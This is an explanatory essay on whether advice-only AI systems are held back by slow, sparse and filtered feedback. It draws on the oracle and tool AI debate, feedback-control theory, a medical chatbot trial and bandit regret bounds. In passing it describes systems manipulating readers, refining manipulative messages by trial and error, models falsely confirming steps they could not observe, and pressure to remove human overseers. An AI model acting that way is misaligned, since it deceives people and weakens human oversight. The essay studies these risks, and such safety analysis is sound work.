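# How much an AI system that only advises people is limited by slow and filtered feedback on its effects

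## Advising, acting directly, and the argument from missing feedback

An advice-only AI system affects the world only through text that people read and may act on. A chatbot that answers questions about tax or medicine is one example. In direct actuation, by contrast, a system runs code, sends orders or controls equipment without a person in between. AI safety researchers have debated advice-only systems for well over a decade, mostly because the reader can refuse a bad plan before anything happens.

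Another argument for the safety of advisory systems is that they get little feedback on their effects. A system that acts directly can try something, see the result and try again within seconds, while one that only advises people learns what its advice led to late, rarely, and only from what people tell it. The advisory system ought therefore to be worse at tasks that take many corrected attempts, and some people see this limitation as a safeguard.

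### One job, two arrangements

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants more visitors to finish their purchases, and lets an AI system edit the live site and read the visitor statistics. The system rewords the checkout button, shows the new wording to half the visitors, compares the two halves at the end of the day and keeps the wording that led to more sales. The next day it tries putting the delivery price on the first page. If the shop has enough traffic to settle one comparison a day, the system can run about thirty trials a month, choosing each one knowing how the earlier ones turned out. Most of the trials can fail without much harm to the project.

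Now suppose the same model has no access to the site. The owner describes the shop in a chat window, gets eight suggestions, and likes three. Two weeks later, in the week of a spring sale, the owner tries two of those. Orders go up. The owner may never mention it again, or may say in a later message that the advice worked. That remark does not show which change helped, whether the sale caused the whole increase, or that the owner never tried the other six suggestions.

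Feedback here means information that reaches the system about the effects of its earlier outputs. Both versions of the system change the shop, but the editing version gets about thirty clean results in a month, while the advising version gets one muddled result at best. The model and its objective are the same in both cases.

### Oracles and tools

The older literature has two names for AI systems that only advise people, one of which is "oracle AI". In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". They considered a system far more intelligent than people, with motives that might be flawed, and examined various methods of controlling it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

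Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit working on AI risk. A forum member reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a driver to take or ignore. He described tools and agents as both starting by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A to the user, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows it can choose whether to build a tool or an agent, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this.

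Karnofsky expected tools to be safer because a tool, as he saw it, has no overriding want and so no reason to trick anyone, and because its users can inspect its reasoning before they act. These reasons have little to do with missing feedback, but his design does bear on it, because the tool treats its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can print a suggestion about how and why to collect it, or use a small set of simple actions that people have approved in advance, such as querying a Google service. Karnofsky expected people to drop steps of human review over time, once those steps had proved reliable. The tool therefore starts with almost no way to learn what its answers led to, and gains one as its users come to trust it.

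Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "just make suggestions" hides most of the difficulty, because a system that explains a plan must choose one explanation from many, and can choose badly. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports with great confidence that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also conceded that he had thought at length about what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not got far in "saying it precisely". The argument from missing feedback is one attempt to specify part of that gain.

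### The objection that every output is an action

The usual reply to such proposals is that there is no real line between advising and acting, because people ask for advice in order to follow it, and so the advice changes the world. The wiki article *Oracle AI*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, notes that an oracle with goals is not causally isolated, because it receives questions and gives answers, and that a very intelligent system could have a deep impact through those two channels alone. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern answers Karnofsky with Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. Many drivers follow the routes that Google Maps and Waze display, and this changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse, since everyone can end up slower when each driver takes the individually quickest road. According to *Tools want to become agents*, people who consult a tool often and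 always follow its recommendations have indirectly made it an agent.

Yudkowsky's *Advanced nonagent* (2016) states the objection most exactly. It divides a standard agent's work into five steps: the agent observes reality, builds a model from its observations, forecasts the effects of possible policies, chooses a policy by the value of its consequences, and carries it out. The agent then observes the results, updates the model and considers new policies. If a designer confines such an agent's output to text and changes nothing else, the text does the job that motors do in a robot. The system still emits whatever it expects to produce the best consequences, and it treats its readers as one more part of the environment to influence.

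According to Yudkowsky, a real change would have to be in how the system chooses a plan. An ordinary agent picks the plan π with the highest E[U | do(π)], where U is the value of what happens and the expectation is conditional on the agent outputting π. This includes the effect of the plan's wording on whether people go along with it. A planning oracle picks the π with the highest E[U | do(π), people carry out π]. Because this calculation assumes that people carry out the plan, the oracle gains nothing by arguing for it.

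All of this is correct, but it doesn't address the question of feedback. Both formulas describe calculations that a system makes before it outputs anything, and a system can compute either one without ever receiving information about the results. The objection is about whether producing text counts as carrying out a policy, which is the fifth step, while the argument from missing feedback is about returning to the first step with new observations.

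Two channels can affect the world equally but return different feedback. For example, two route planners might have the same maps and equally obedient drivers, but one receives the cars' positions every few seconds while the other prints directions on paper. Either can jam a side street, but only the one that receives positions can detect the jam and send the next cars elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

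Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some strategies come to light only when someone tries something, observes the result and tries again.
2. An advice-only system learns of its effects late, rarely and through people.
3. Neither prediction nor the feedback that does arrive makes up for the loss.
4. Nobody connects the system to tools that restore the loop.

Therefore an advice-only system is less able to succeed by trial and error than a system that acts directly.

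The first premise needs only some strategies of this kind, and the shop example includes some. Thought alone cannot reliably settle which of two button wordings will sell more garden chairs in March, though anyone can see in advance that a dead link needs mending. Gwern collects evidence from statistics that experiments do better when earlier results guide later ones. Experimenters who check results during a trial can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial would need. Shifting effort towards the quantities that prove hard to estimate can reduce the total variance of the estimates, with gains of 50 percent or more over an even split. These gains are large, but an experimenter who cannot make such adjustments still learns a good deal from a fixed design.

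Gwern also makes the wider claim that a system able to choose its actions will be more intelligent than one that can't. Much of his support for this comes from choices internal to the computation or to training, such as which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from. A system that only advises people can still make all of these choices.

Premise 2 describes how people ordinarily use such systems, and it could be true of some deployments but not others. An owner who pastes the day's sales figures into the chat every evening makes it largely false.

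The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the hardest to judge in general. Karnofsky's tool relies on prediction alone, since it scores each action by a forecast from fixed data. If the forecasts are good enough, the first suggestion works and there is nothing to correct. Yudkowsky called the forecasting component of that design "magical", meaning that nobody had said how it would work. How far prediction can replace trying things out varies a great deal between tasks.

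The fourth premise is a claim about what people will choose to do, and the incentives work against it. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car, for example, changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval. Gwern gives the commercial reason. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process, so the firm that removes the overseer wins. Tools that let a system search, run code or keep records can restore the feedback loop even where a person still makes the final decision.

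The conclusion is about what a system can achieve, not whether it has goals, so people can accept the argument whether or not they think language models want anything. A system that gets no feedback can still have bad aims, and it may achieve them at the first attempt if the task is easy or its predictions are good. A thermostat gets excellent feedback but has nothing that most people would call an aim.

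Missing feedback hinders useful strategies as well as harmful ones. The same lack of feedback that stops a system from refining a manipulative message over fifty attempts also stops it from refining a physiotherapy programme or a lesson on fractions. Anyone who proposes missing feedback as a safety measure must therefore accept a less useful system, and show that harmful strategies depend on trial and error at least as heavily as useful ones do.

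### Open and closed loops

Engineers call this the distinction between closed loops, where later actions depend on the observed results of earlier ones, and open loops, where they don't. A heater with a thermostat is a closed loop because it measures the room's temperature and adjusts. A toaster on a timer is an open loop because it heats the bread for two minutes however brown it gets.

Gordon Seidoh Worley (2024) applied the distinction to AI in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. An open-loop machine for making paperclips may be very good at it, but it cannot improve by noticing that output has dropped. A person has to improve it, and Worley argued that this makes it safer because the person has an occasion to apply human judgement. He suggested a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop and guessed, without a calculation, that it would make the world perhaps 20 percent safer.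 When a commenter objected that the proposal achieved safety by crippling capability, Worley agreed that this was the intention. Another commenter pointed out that factories have run closed-loop controllers containing neural networks since the mid-1990s, with hard limits on how fast and how far the controllers may change anything.

A third commenter tightened the definition in a way that matters for language models, which produce text piece by piece and take each piece back in as input for the next. Under the tighter definition, the loop closes only when the model also receives some evaluation of how well its output served its purpose. An adviser learns something about the shop when it is told "the shorter form lost us orders", but not when it rereads its own eight suggestions.

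Worley himself listed the scheme's weak points. No physical system is perfectly open-loop, and joining two open-loop systems can create a closed loop. A language model whose parameters never change may still adapt through its memory or its context, the text it is currently processing. A person who reads the output, sees what happens and returns with a new request also closes the loop.

It helps, then, to ask where a lesson can stay once it has arrived. There are three places.

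- **The current conversation.** The owner reports that the shorter form lost orders, and the next suggestion takes this into account. When the conversation ends, the lesson goes with it.
- **A memory.** The system or its operator stores a note and loads it into later conversations. The lesson now lasts for months, but it helps only those conversations that draw on the same store.
- **The trained weights.** These are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A developer can gather reactions from many conversations and train on them, and the lesson then reaches every user of the new version, though none of them before that version comes out.

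A system may learn from feedback in one of these places but not in another. A chatbot with no memory between conversations may still adapt during one, and the next round of training may change a chatbot that ignores everything within a conversation. A model that practised on thousands of tasks with instant results before it had any users also retains what it learned, in its weights, when it starts giving advice. Restricting it to advice limits only what it can learn from then on.

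### The exchange over Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) directly raises the question of whether what matters is acting on advice or getting results back. It proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and give probabilities for answers without pursuing goals of its own. Controlling feedback is part of the plan for keeping it that way. The training objective would not depend on the system's interactions with the real world, and for some questions the system would make its prediction for an imagined world in which it did not exist, so that it could not make an election forecast accurate by swaying voters. The paper also describes how someone could undo the design by asking the system what to do to reach a goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action.

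In the forum thread on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter replied that anybody who runs the experiments the system suggests, or acts on any of its advice, has an agent. Another answered that whether the system is an agent depends on its training, and that nobody was proposing to train it on the outcomes of its experiments. A third took the original remark to mean only that an oracle can have agent-like qualities if people follow its plans. A defender of the oracle idea agreed that people could turn such a system into an agent, but read the remark as a stronger claim, that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once anyone acts on its answers, and rejected that claim as plainly false. The defender argued that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, and therefore change depending on what people will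 do with them. An oracle's answers, on this view, follow a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how people respond. The defender accepted that an oracle in an automated feedback loop with its environment could become dangerous, and considered this much more worrying than asking it for a plan.

Elsewhere in the thread, a participant replaced the yes-or-no question with a spectrum. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes, when it measures them over long periods, when the feedback loop with the world is tight, and when much of the world lies between the model and the outcome. A system trained on a company's share price, acting and observing many times a second for years, would be at the top. Current reinforcement learning for language models is well below that, and a system scored only on its outputs during training is at the bottom. A sceptic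 accepted the spectrum but doubted that anyone could stay at the low end by choice, arguing that it is easy to turn an oracle into some kind of agent by accident once its outputs affect the world in any consistent way, "even absent feedback loops".

The sceptic may be right about agency, since a system can pursue an outcome using prediction alone. But the defender is right that trial and error depends on feedback. One participant asked about people who would request robot code from an oracle and load it without filtering it. Even then, if the robot falls over, the system can use the failure to improve its next program only if someone reports it, for example by pasting in the error log. The system has then completed one trial and can begin another.

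## Delay, sparsity and filtering: three different losses

According to premise 2, an advice-only system learns of its effects late, rarely and through people. These are three losses, and any one can occur without the others.

Delay is the time between an output and the arrival of information about its effect. Sparsity is the share of outputs, or of steps in a plan, whose effects nobody ever reports. Filtering is the loss or distortion of information caused by a person choosing what to notice and report.

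### One loss at a time

Chess by post involves delay but almost no sparsity or filtering. The player waits a week for each reply, but the reply always comes, it gives the opponent's move exactly, and the position doesn't change in the meantime. People have played excellent chess this way. The delay mainly limits how many games they can learn from in a lifetime.

Emergency doctors get sparse feedback on their decisions. Blood results are accurate and come back within the hour. But when a doctor diagnoses chest pain as muscle strain and sends the patient home, usually nobody calls to say whether the patient later had a heart attack. After ten years, the doctor may have made tens of thousands of such decisions and heard the outcome of a few hundred.

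Feedback can be prompt and frequent but still mislead because it is filtered. If a client phones a consultant the same evening whenever a suggestion works but never mentions the others, the consultant will overestimate how often the suggestions work.

Sparsity and filtering are easy to confuse because both leave gaps in the record. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions and 50 of them work. One client reports on every second suggestion, whatever the outcome, so the system receives reports of about 25 successes and 25 failures and correctly estimates that about half its suggestions work. Another client reports all 50 successes and none of the failures. If the system treats these reports as representative, it will estimate that its advice always works, and another thousand suggestions will only increase its confidence. But if it has information about this client's reporting habit, it can count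 each missing report as a failure. It then has the outcomes of all 100 suggestions, compared with 50 from the first client.

The remedies differ too. Email would remove the delay in postal chess but would not help the doctor, who needs someone to follow up the patients. The consultant needs the client to agree in advance to report failures. The online shop case has all three problems: the adviser waits two weeks, hears nothing more about six suggestions, and gets a message only if the owner chooses to send one.

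### When a full report does not settle the cause

Attribution can remain a further problem even when a report is prompt, complete and honest. Suppose someone with a bad back starts doing stretches a chatbot suggested. The same week, they buy a firmer mattress, take ibuprofen and follow a physiotherapist's video. A month later the pain has gone, and they tell the chatbot all of this. The system now has all the information the user has, but the user doesn't know what cured the pain, which might have gone away by itself.

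People who look for health advice often combine several sources. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers. For health information, 98 percent used search engines and 68 percent used health websites, while only 63 people used chatbots. About half of the chatbot users followed the advice they got, and about a fifth cross-checked it. If someone didn't follow the advice, their later recovery is no evidence that it was good, and a system that receives only the message "I feel better" cannot determine whether the person followed the advice.

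Solving this requires a comparison, which even a very thorough reader may be unable to supply. The system that edited the shop's site created its own comparison by showing the new button to only half the visitors. An adviser rarely has a second patient with the same back problem who did everything the first did except the stretches. Even the postal chess player has a similar problem, because losing on move 60 does not show which earlier move was the mistake.

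### What a report is worth

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) proves a limit on how much any observation can help a controller, meaning anything that acts on a system to steer it. The limit uses two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If something is equally likely to be in any of several states, its entropy in bits is the number of yes/no questions needed to identify the state when each question halves the possibilities, so eight states give 3 bits. In general, entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of state x. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing lowers the entropy of another on average. Here, I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) is the information that the controller's state C carries about the state X of the thing it controls, and H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once C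 is known.

The theorem then reads:

ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop, maximum) + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes with one action. The first term on the right is the most entropy that any available action could remove without observation, and the second is the information the controller has gathered.

The proof treats a controller with an observation as a collection of blind controllers, one for each thing it might have observed. The observation cuts the average uncertainty from H(X) to H(X|C), a drop of I(X;C). Each blind controller's action can then remove at most the open-loop maximum. Pooling the results over all possible observations cannot lower the uncertainty, so the total drop is at most I(X;C) plus the open-loop maximum.

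Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, and a controller can only turn it by a chosen number of places. If the controller cannot observe the dial, the uncertainty stays at 3 bits, because any turn, even a random one, leaves all eight positions equally likely. Now suppose a person tells the controller whether the dial is in positions 1 to 4. If it is, the controller leaves it alone, and if not, it turns the dial by four places. Either way the dial ends up in positions 1 to 4, with 2 bits of uncertainty left. The answer has removed one bit, which is the most any yes/no answer could remove.

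Many answers yield less than one bit. The answer to "Is it at position 1?" is no seven times out of eight, so it yields about 0.54 bits on average. "Did that fix it?" has the same problem whenever fixes are rare. Errors also reduce the information. A question that splits the possibilities evenly yields about 0.53 bits if the person answers wrongly one time in ten, and nothing if they are wrong half the time. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd showed that a sensor that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right, because the controller can do the opposite of what the reading suggests. Likewise, a person who distorts feedback consistently is less of an obstacle than one who distorts it unpredictably, provided that the system knows the pattern.

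Repeating a question adds no information either. Asking the halving question twice still yields one bit, whereas three well-chosen questions determine the dial's setting exactly. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, give the general rule that when a controller acts repeatedly, a new observation lowers the entropy further only if it contains information that earlier ones did not. An AI adviser therefore learns very little from a client's tenth "great, thanks" about the same piece of advice.

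Delay makes an answer less valuable if the device moves before the answer arrives. If someone spins the dial after the person has looked at it, the answer carries no information about where the dial is now. In postal chess, the board doesn't change while a letter is in the mail, so a week-old letter is as informative as a fresh one.

### Actions that need no report

If the controller also has a reset button that sends the dial to position 1 from anywhere, pressing it removes all 3 bits of uncertainty without any report. Turning the dial only rearranges the possible states, while the reset maps many states to one. Touchette and Lloyd show that this difference determines how much a blind controller can do. Restarting a computer is a reset of this kind, so advice to restart often works whichever program has frozen.

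A one-bit report can also reduce the final uncertainty by more than one bit. Suppose two buttons replace the reset. If the dial is in positions 1 to 4, button A moves it to position 1 and button B moves it up four positions. If the dial is in positions 5 to 8, button A leaves it alone and button B moves it to position 1. Pressing either button blind lowers the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. But if a person says which half the dial is in, the controller can press the right button and bring the dial to position 1 for certain, leaving 0 bits of uncertainty instead of 2.

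This is consistent with the theorem. The 2004 paper makes explicit that the open-loop maximum covers every possible starting uncertainty, not just the actual one. If the dial were already known to be in the lower half, button A alone would remove 2 bits, and adding the 1 bit of feedback gives 3. A reader who reports very little can therefore make a large difference to a system that has several powerful but specific remedies. For example, a single test that distinguishes a bacterial infection from a viral one can help a doctor decide whether to use antibiotics.

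Sparse reports are a serious handicap when a system generates uncertainty on its own. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic process, in which tiny differences grow with every step, and a controller that nudged the process towards a fixed value whenever it came near. The controller held the process close to that value from step 50 to step 150, and the process began to wander again as soon as they switched the controller off. If such a process gains one bit of uncertainty per step, the controller needs at least one new bit of information about it per step to keep up. Monthly reports may therefore be enough for advice about an orchard but useless during a bank run.

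### What the theorem leaves open

A controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state without reaching its goal. A dial that is certainly at position 5 has zero entropy, but that doesn't help someone who wanted it at position 1. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged in their first paper that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", though they regarded the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. Some goals don't require low entropy. For example, a vandal who wants to disorder a filing cabinet doesn't need to know how the files were arranged.

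The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a controller may not use all the information it has. The theorem also covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, and it leaves out the connections between earlier measurements and the present action. For advice, it matters more that I(X;C) counts everything the controller knows about the present state, including a description that someone typed in before the first answer as well as feedback on earlier outputs.

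Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, replace entropy with a more familiar goal, a reward that adds up over many steps. They consider a world with n states and m possible actions in each, and start from complete ignorance of how actions lead from one state to the next. They prove that the best policy, a fixed rule that assigns an action to every state, carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about that world. With eight states and two actions, this comes to 8 bits. The figure is the same whether the information came from the system's own trials, from training on other people's records or from a designer. Success in such a world therefore requires knowledge, but the result does not show that the knowledge has to come from feedback after deployment.

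### Filtering measured in a medical trial

Medicine offers good evidence of how much gets lost when information has to pass through people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that fitted each scenario. Participants imagined themselves as the patient. Some discussed the case with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant.

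When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and picked the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group did about as well as these people on the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

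Part of the drop occurred as users passed information to the models. In conversation, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 percent of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0 percent and Command R+ in 73.2 percent, whereas each had scored above 90 percent when given the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant seems to have held details back on purpose to test the model's suggestions against them.

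Omissions of this kind can happen even when people are careful. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 participants worried that if they started with their most serious symptoms, they might forget to mention something else important. Omissions also don't explain all of this first drop, because the models handled some messages badly. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

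The rest of the drop occurred between the models' suggestions and the users' final answers. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of the final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the models' suggestions.

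This second loss affects what a reader does with the output rather than the feedback itself, but it can make any later feedback misleading. Suppose the model mentions gallstones and indigestion, and the reader remembers only the indigestion. If the reader later writes that antacids did nothing, that report is accurate but covers only half of the advice, and the system may treat it as covering all of it.

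When Bean and colleagues had one model play the patient for another, a cheaper test than recruiting people, the simulation did not measure the filter accurately. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Their scores on individual scenarios also had no relation to how well people named conditions in the same scenarios.

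### Newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were old by the time the results came out in February 2026. The closest thing to a repeat with a newer model is a Chinese trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI assistance with ordinary internet searches. It finished in July 2025 but apparently has no published results yet. A general practitioner who co-authored the British trial argued in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

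Lack of medical knowledge is not the main obstacle. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that in a 2026 test, 21 models, including GPT-5, got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time but did poorly at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Several other 2026 tests gave models incomplete or slanted information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5, cases in which the right response was sometimes to ask for more facts before advising. The models often failed to ask, and when a case had too little information, they tended to advise prematurely that the problem was not urgent.

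*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) found something similar with seven models, including the older GPT-4o, that guided people through wound care. The models often confirmed objects they could not see ("Yes, that is tape") or treated a step as complete when nothing in the conversation showed that it was. Treating a missing report as a report of success is more dangerous than not knowing whether the step succeeded. Richer background information reduced the average error rate from 68 to 55 percent, but the best model still made errors in 39 percent of its responses. Adding the full written procedure caused 35 responses to jump ahead to a later step when they had not done so before, and stopped only 7 from doing so.

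Slanted reports can also change the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, and varied details such as whether family or friends played down the symptoms. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), such remarks multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7. Because the test used written cases, it measures how strongly a slanted account affects the answer, not how often real patients give one.

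The loss also depends on the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 participants, students who used a language model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Medical students presumably know better than the general public which findings to type in and which suggestions to take seriously. For untrained users, the system can draw out some of the relevant findings by asking questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a prototype that had to ask the user four to ten clarifying questions before answering.

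### From describing a problem to reporting a result

Bean and colleagues measured the loss of information about a situation, not about the results of past advice, since no participant followed the advice and reported back. The trial is still relevant to premise 2, because both kinds of information pass through a person who decides what is worth typing. Participants had a complete written account of the case, yet more than half of the sampled opening messages left something out. Real patients have no such account and must first notice their symptoms. They also have more at stake than the participants, who were paid £2.25 for the session.

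A result is often simpler to describe than a problem, and "the rash has gone" leaves little to omit. But people have to describe a problem to get help with it, while someone whose rash has gone has no particular reason to write again. It is reasonable to expect reports of results to be less filtered but much sparser than descriptions of problems, although the trial could not test either. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that information is lost when people relay it, but hardly any evidence about how rarely results are reported. Its figures would also be a poor guide to reports from laboratory staff who fill in the same form after every experiment.

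## What delay and few rounds cost a learner

According to premise 1, some strategies can be found only by trial and error. Repeated attempts can make success much more likely, even if the system learns nothing between them. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 attempts and 95 percent for 300. A novelist who sends the same manuscript to 300 publishers, without using the rejection letters to revise it, is retrying blindly in this sense.

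Feedback helps only if it makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Mathematicians, thinking mostly of clinical trials and online advertising, have worked out how much of that benefit remains when results arrive late or in a few large batches. Their theorems support premise 1 for some kinds of task and weaken it for others.

### Bandits and regret

The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces K machines with unknown average payouts, plays one at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of clinical trials, where the machines are treatments and a payout is a cured patient. Trying a doubtful treatment yields information, but the patient may go uncured when another treatment would have worked.

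Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

Regret = T · μ* − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here T is the number of trials, μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the option the learner chooses at trial t. Suppose 5 percent of visitors buy when they see one wording of the shop's button and 4 percent buy when they see another. If the learner shows the worse wording to 3,000 visitors, its regret is 30 sales.

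A learner that sees every result before its next choice can keep its worst-case regret to about √(KT) over T choices among K options. The square root comes from the difficulty of telling similar options apart. If two options' average rewards differ by Δ, random variation hides the difference until the learner has tried each about 1/Δ² times. Each trial of the worse option adds Δ to the regret, so identifying the better one adds about 1/Δ in total, while never identifying it adds at most ΔT. These two amounts are equal when Δ = 1/√T, and the regret is then about √T. Regret is lower when the gap is larger, because the learner detects it sooner, and when the gap is smaller, because each wrong choice loses less.

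The same reasoning applies to sparse feedback. If only one user in a hundred reports back, and whether they report doesn't depend on the result, the learner needs a hundred times as many trials to detect a given gap, and its worst-case regret rises tenfold.

### Late results

The effect of delay depends on whether the process that generates results stays the same. In a stochastic problem, each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial problem, the results can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to the regret in stochastic problems but multiplies it in adversarial ones.

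One method for stochastic problems wraps an ordinary learning algorithm in a system that keeps a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm selects an option, it receives a stored result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result arrives. The delay doesn't affect what the algorithm learns from each result, because all of an option's results come from the same unchanging distribution. To bound the extra regret, multiply each option's gap from the best one by the largest number of its results outstanding at any time, then add these products across the options.

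Suppose the shop has 1,000 visitors a day and learns of each sale two weeks late. At most 14,000 results are outstanding at any time, so if the two wordings' sales rates differ by one percentage point, the delay loses at most 140 sales in total, however long the shop runs. Showing the worse wording for a whole year would lose 3,650 sales.

This result assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome, which is false when people report a cure at once and a disappointment months later. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which feedback on the best option arrives immediately and feedback on the others arrives late. The learner receives no feedback during its first D/20 choices, where D is the longest possible delay, unless it happens to try the best option among them. Every method then risks a regret of order D, though the learner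 incurs this loss only once.

For adversarial problems with a delay of d trials, Joulani and colleagues run d + 1 copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its own result back before its next turn. But each copy learns from only a fraction of the trials, so the combined regret is about √((d + 1)KT), which is √(d + 1) times the regret without delay. They said that they could not prove this increase unavoidable for bandits, and part of it turned out to be avoidable. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) shows that the best achievable regret is of order √((K + d)T), apart from logarithmic factors. In *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (2023), Van der Hoeven, Zierahn and colleagues explain that delay and seeing only the result of the chosen option add separately to the regret.

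The difference between the two formulas matters when there are many options. With 100 options and a delay of 100 trials, the older formula gives ten times as much regret as there would be without delay, and the newer one gives 1.4 times as much. With two options, the newer formula still gives about seven times as much. If the delays vary, their sum D replaces dT, and *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives the corresponding lower limit as √(KT) + √D. In all these adversarial cases, unlike the stochastic one, a constant delay keeps adding regret for as long as the learner keeps choosing.

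### Few rounds

Results may also come in rounds, so the learner runs a whole batch of trials before seeing any of their results. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) starts from clinical trials, in which doctors treat groups of patients at the same time and use each group's results to design the next trial. In its procedure for two treatments, half the patients get each treatment in every round except the last. After each round, a statistical test checks whether one treatment is clearly better, and if so, all later patients get it. If there is still no clear winner by the last round, everyone in that round gets the treatment with the better average so far, because nobody could use the information from more exploration.

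Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options by dropping the clearly inferior ones after each round. They proved that with M rounds, planned in advance, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

√K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent of T is 1 with a single round and falls quickly towards 1/2, its value when the learner sees every result at once. For a million trials, leaving out √K and the logarithmic factors, the formula gives these values:

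| Rounds | Exponent of T | Regret | Multiple of full adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,680 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,580 | 1.6 |
| A result after every trial | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Going from one round to two removes 99 percent of the regret, and adding rounds after the fourth gains little.

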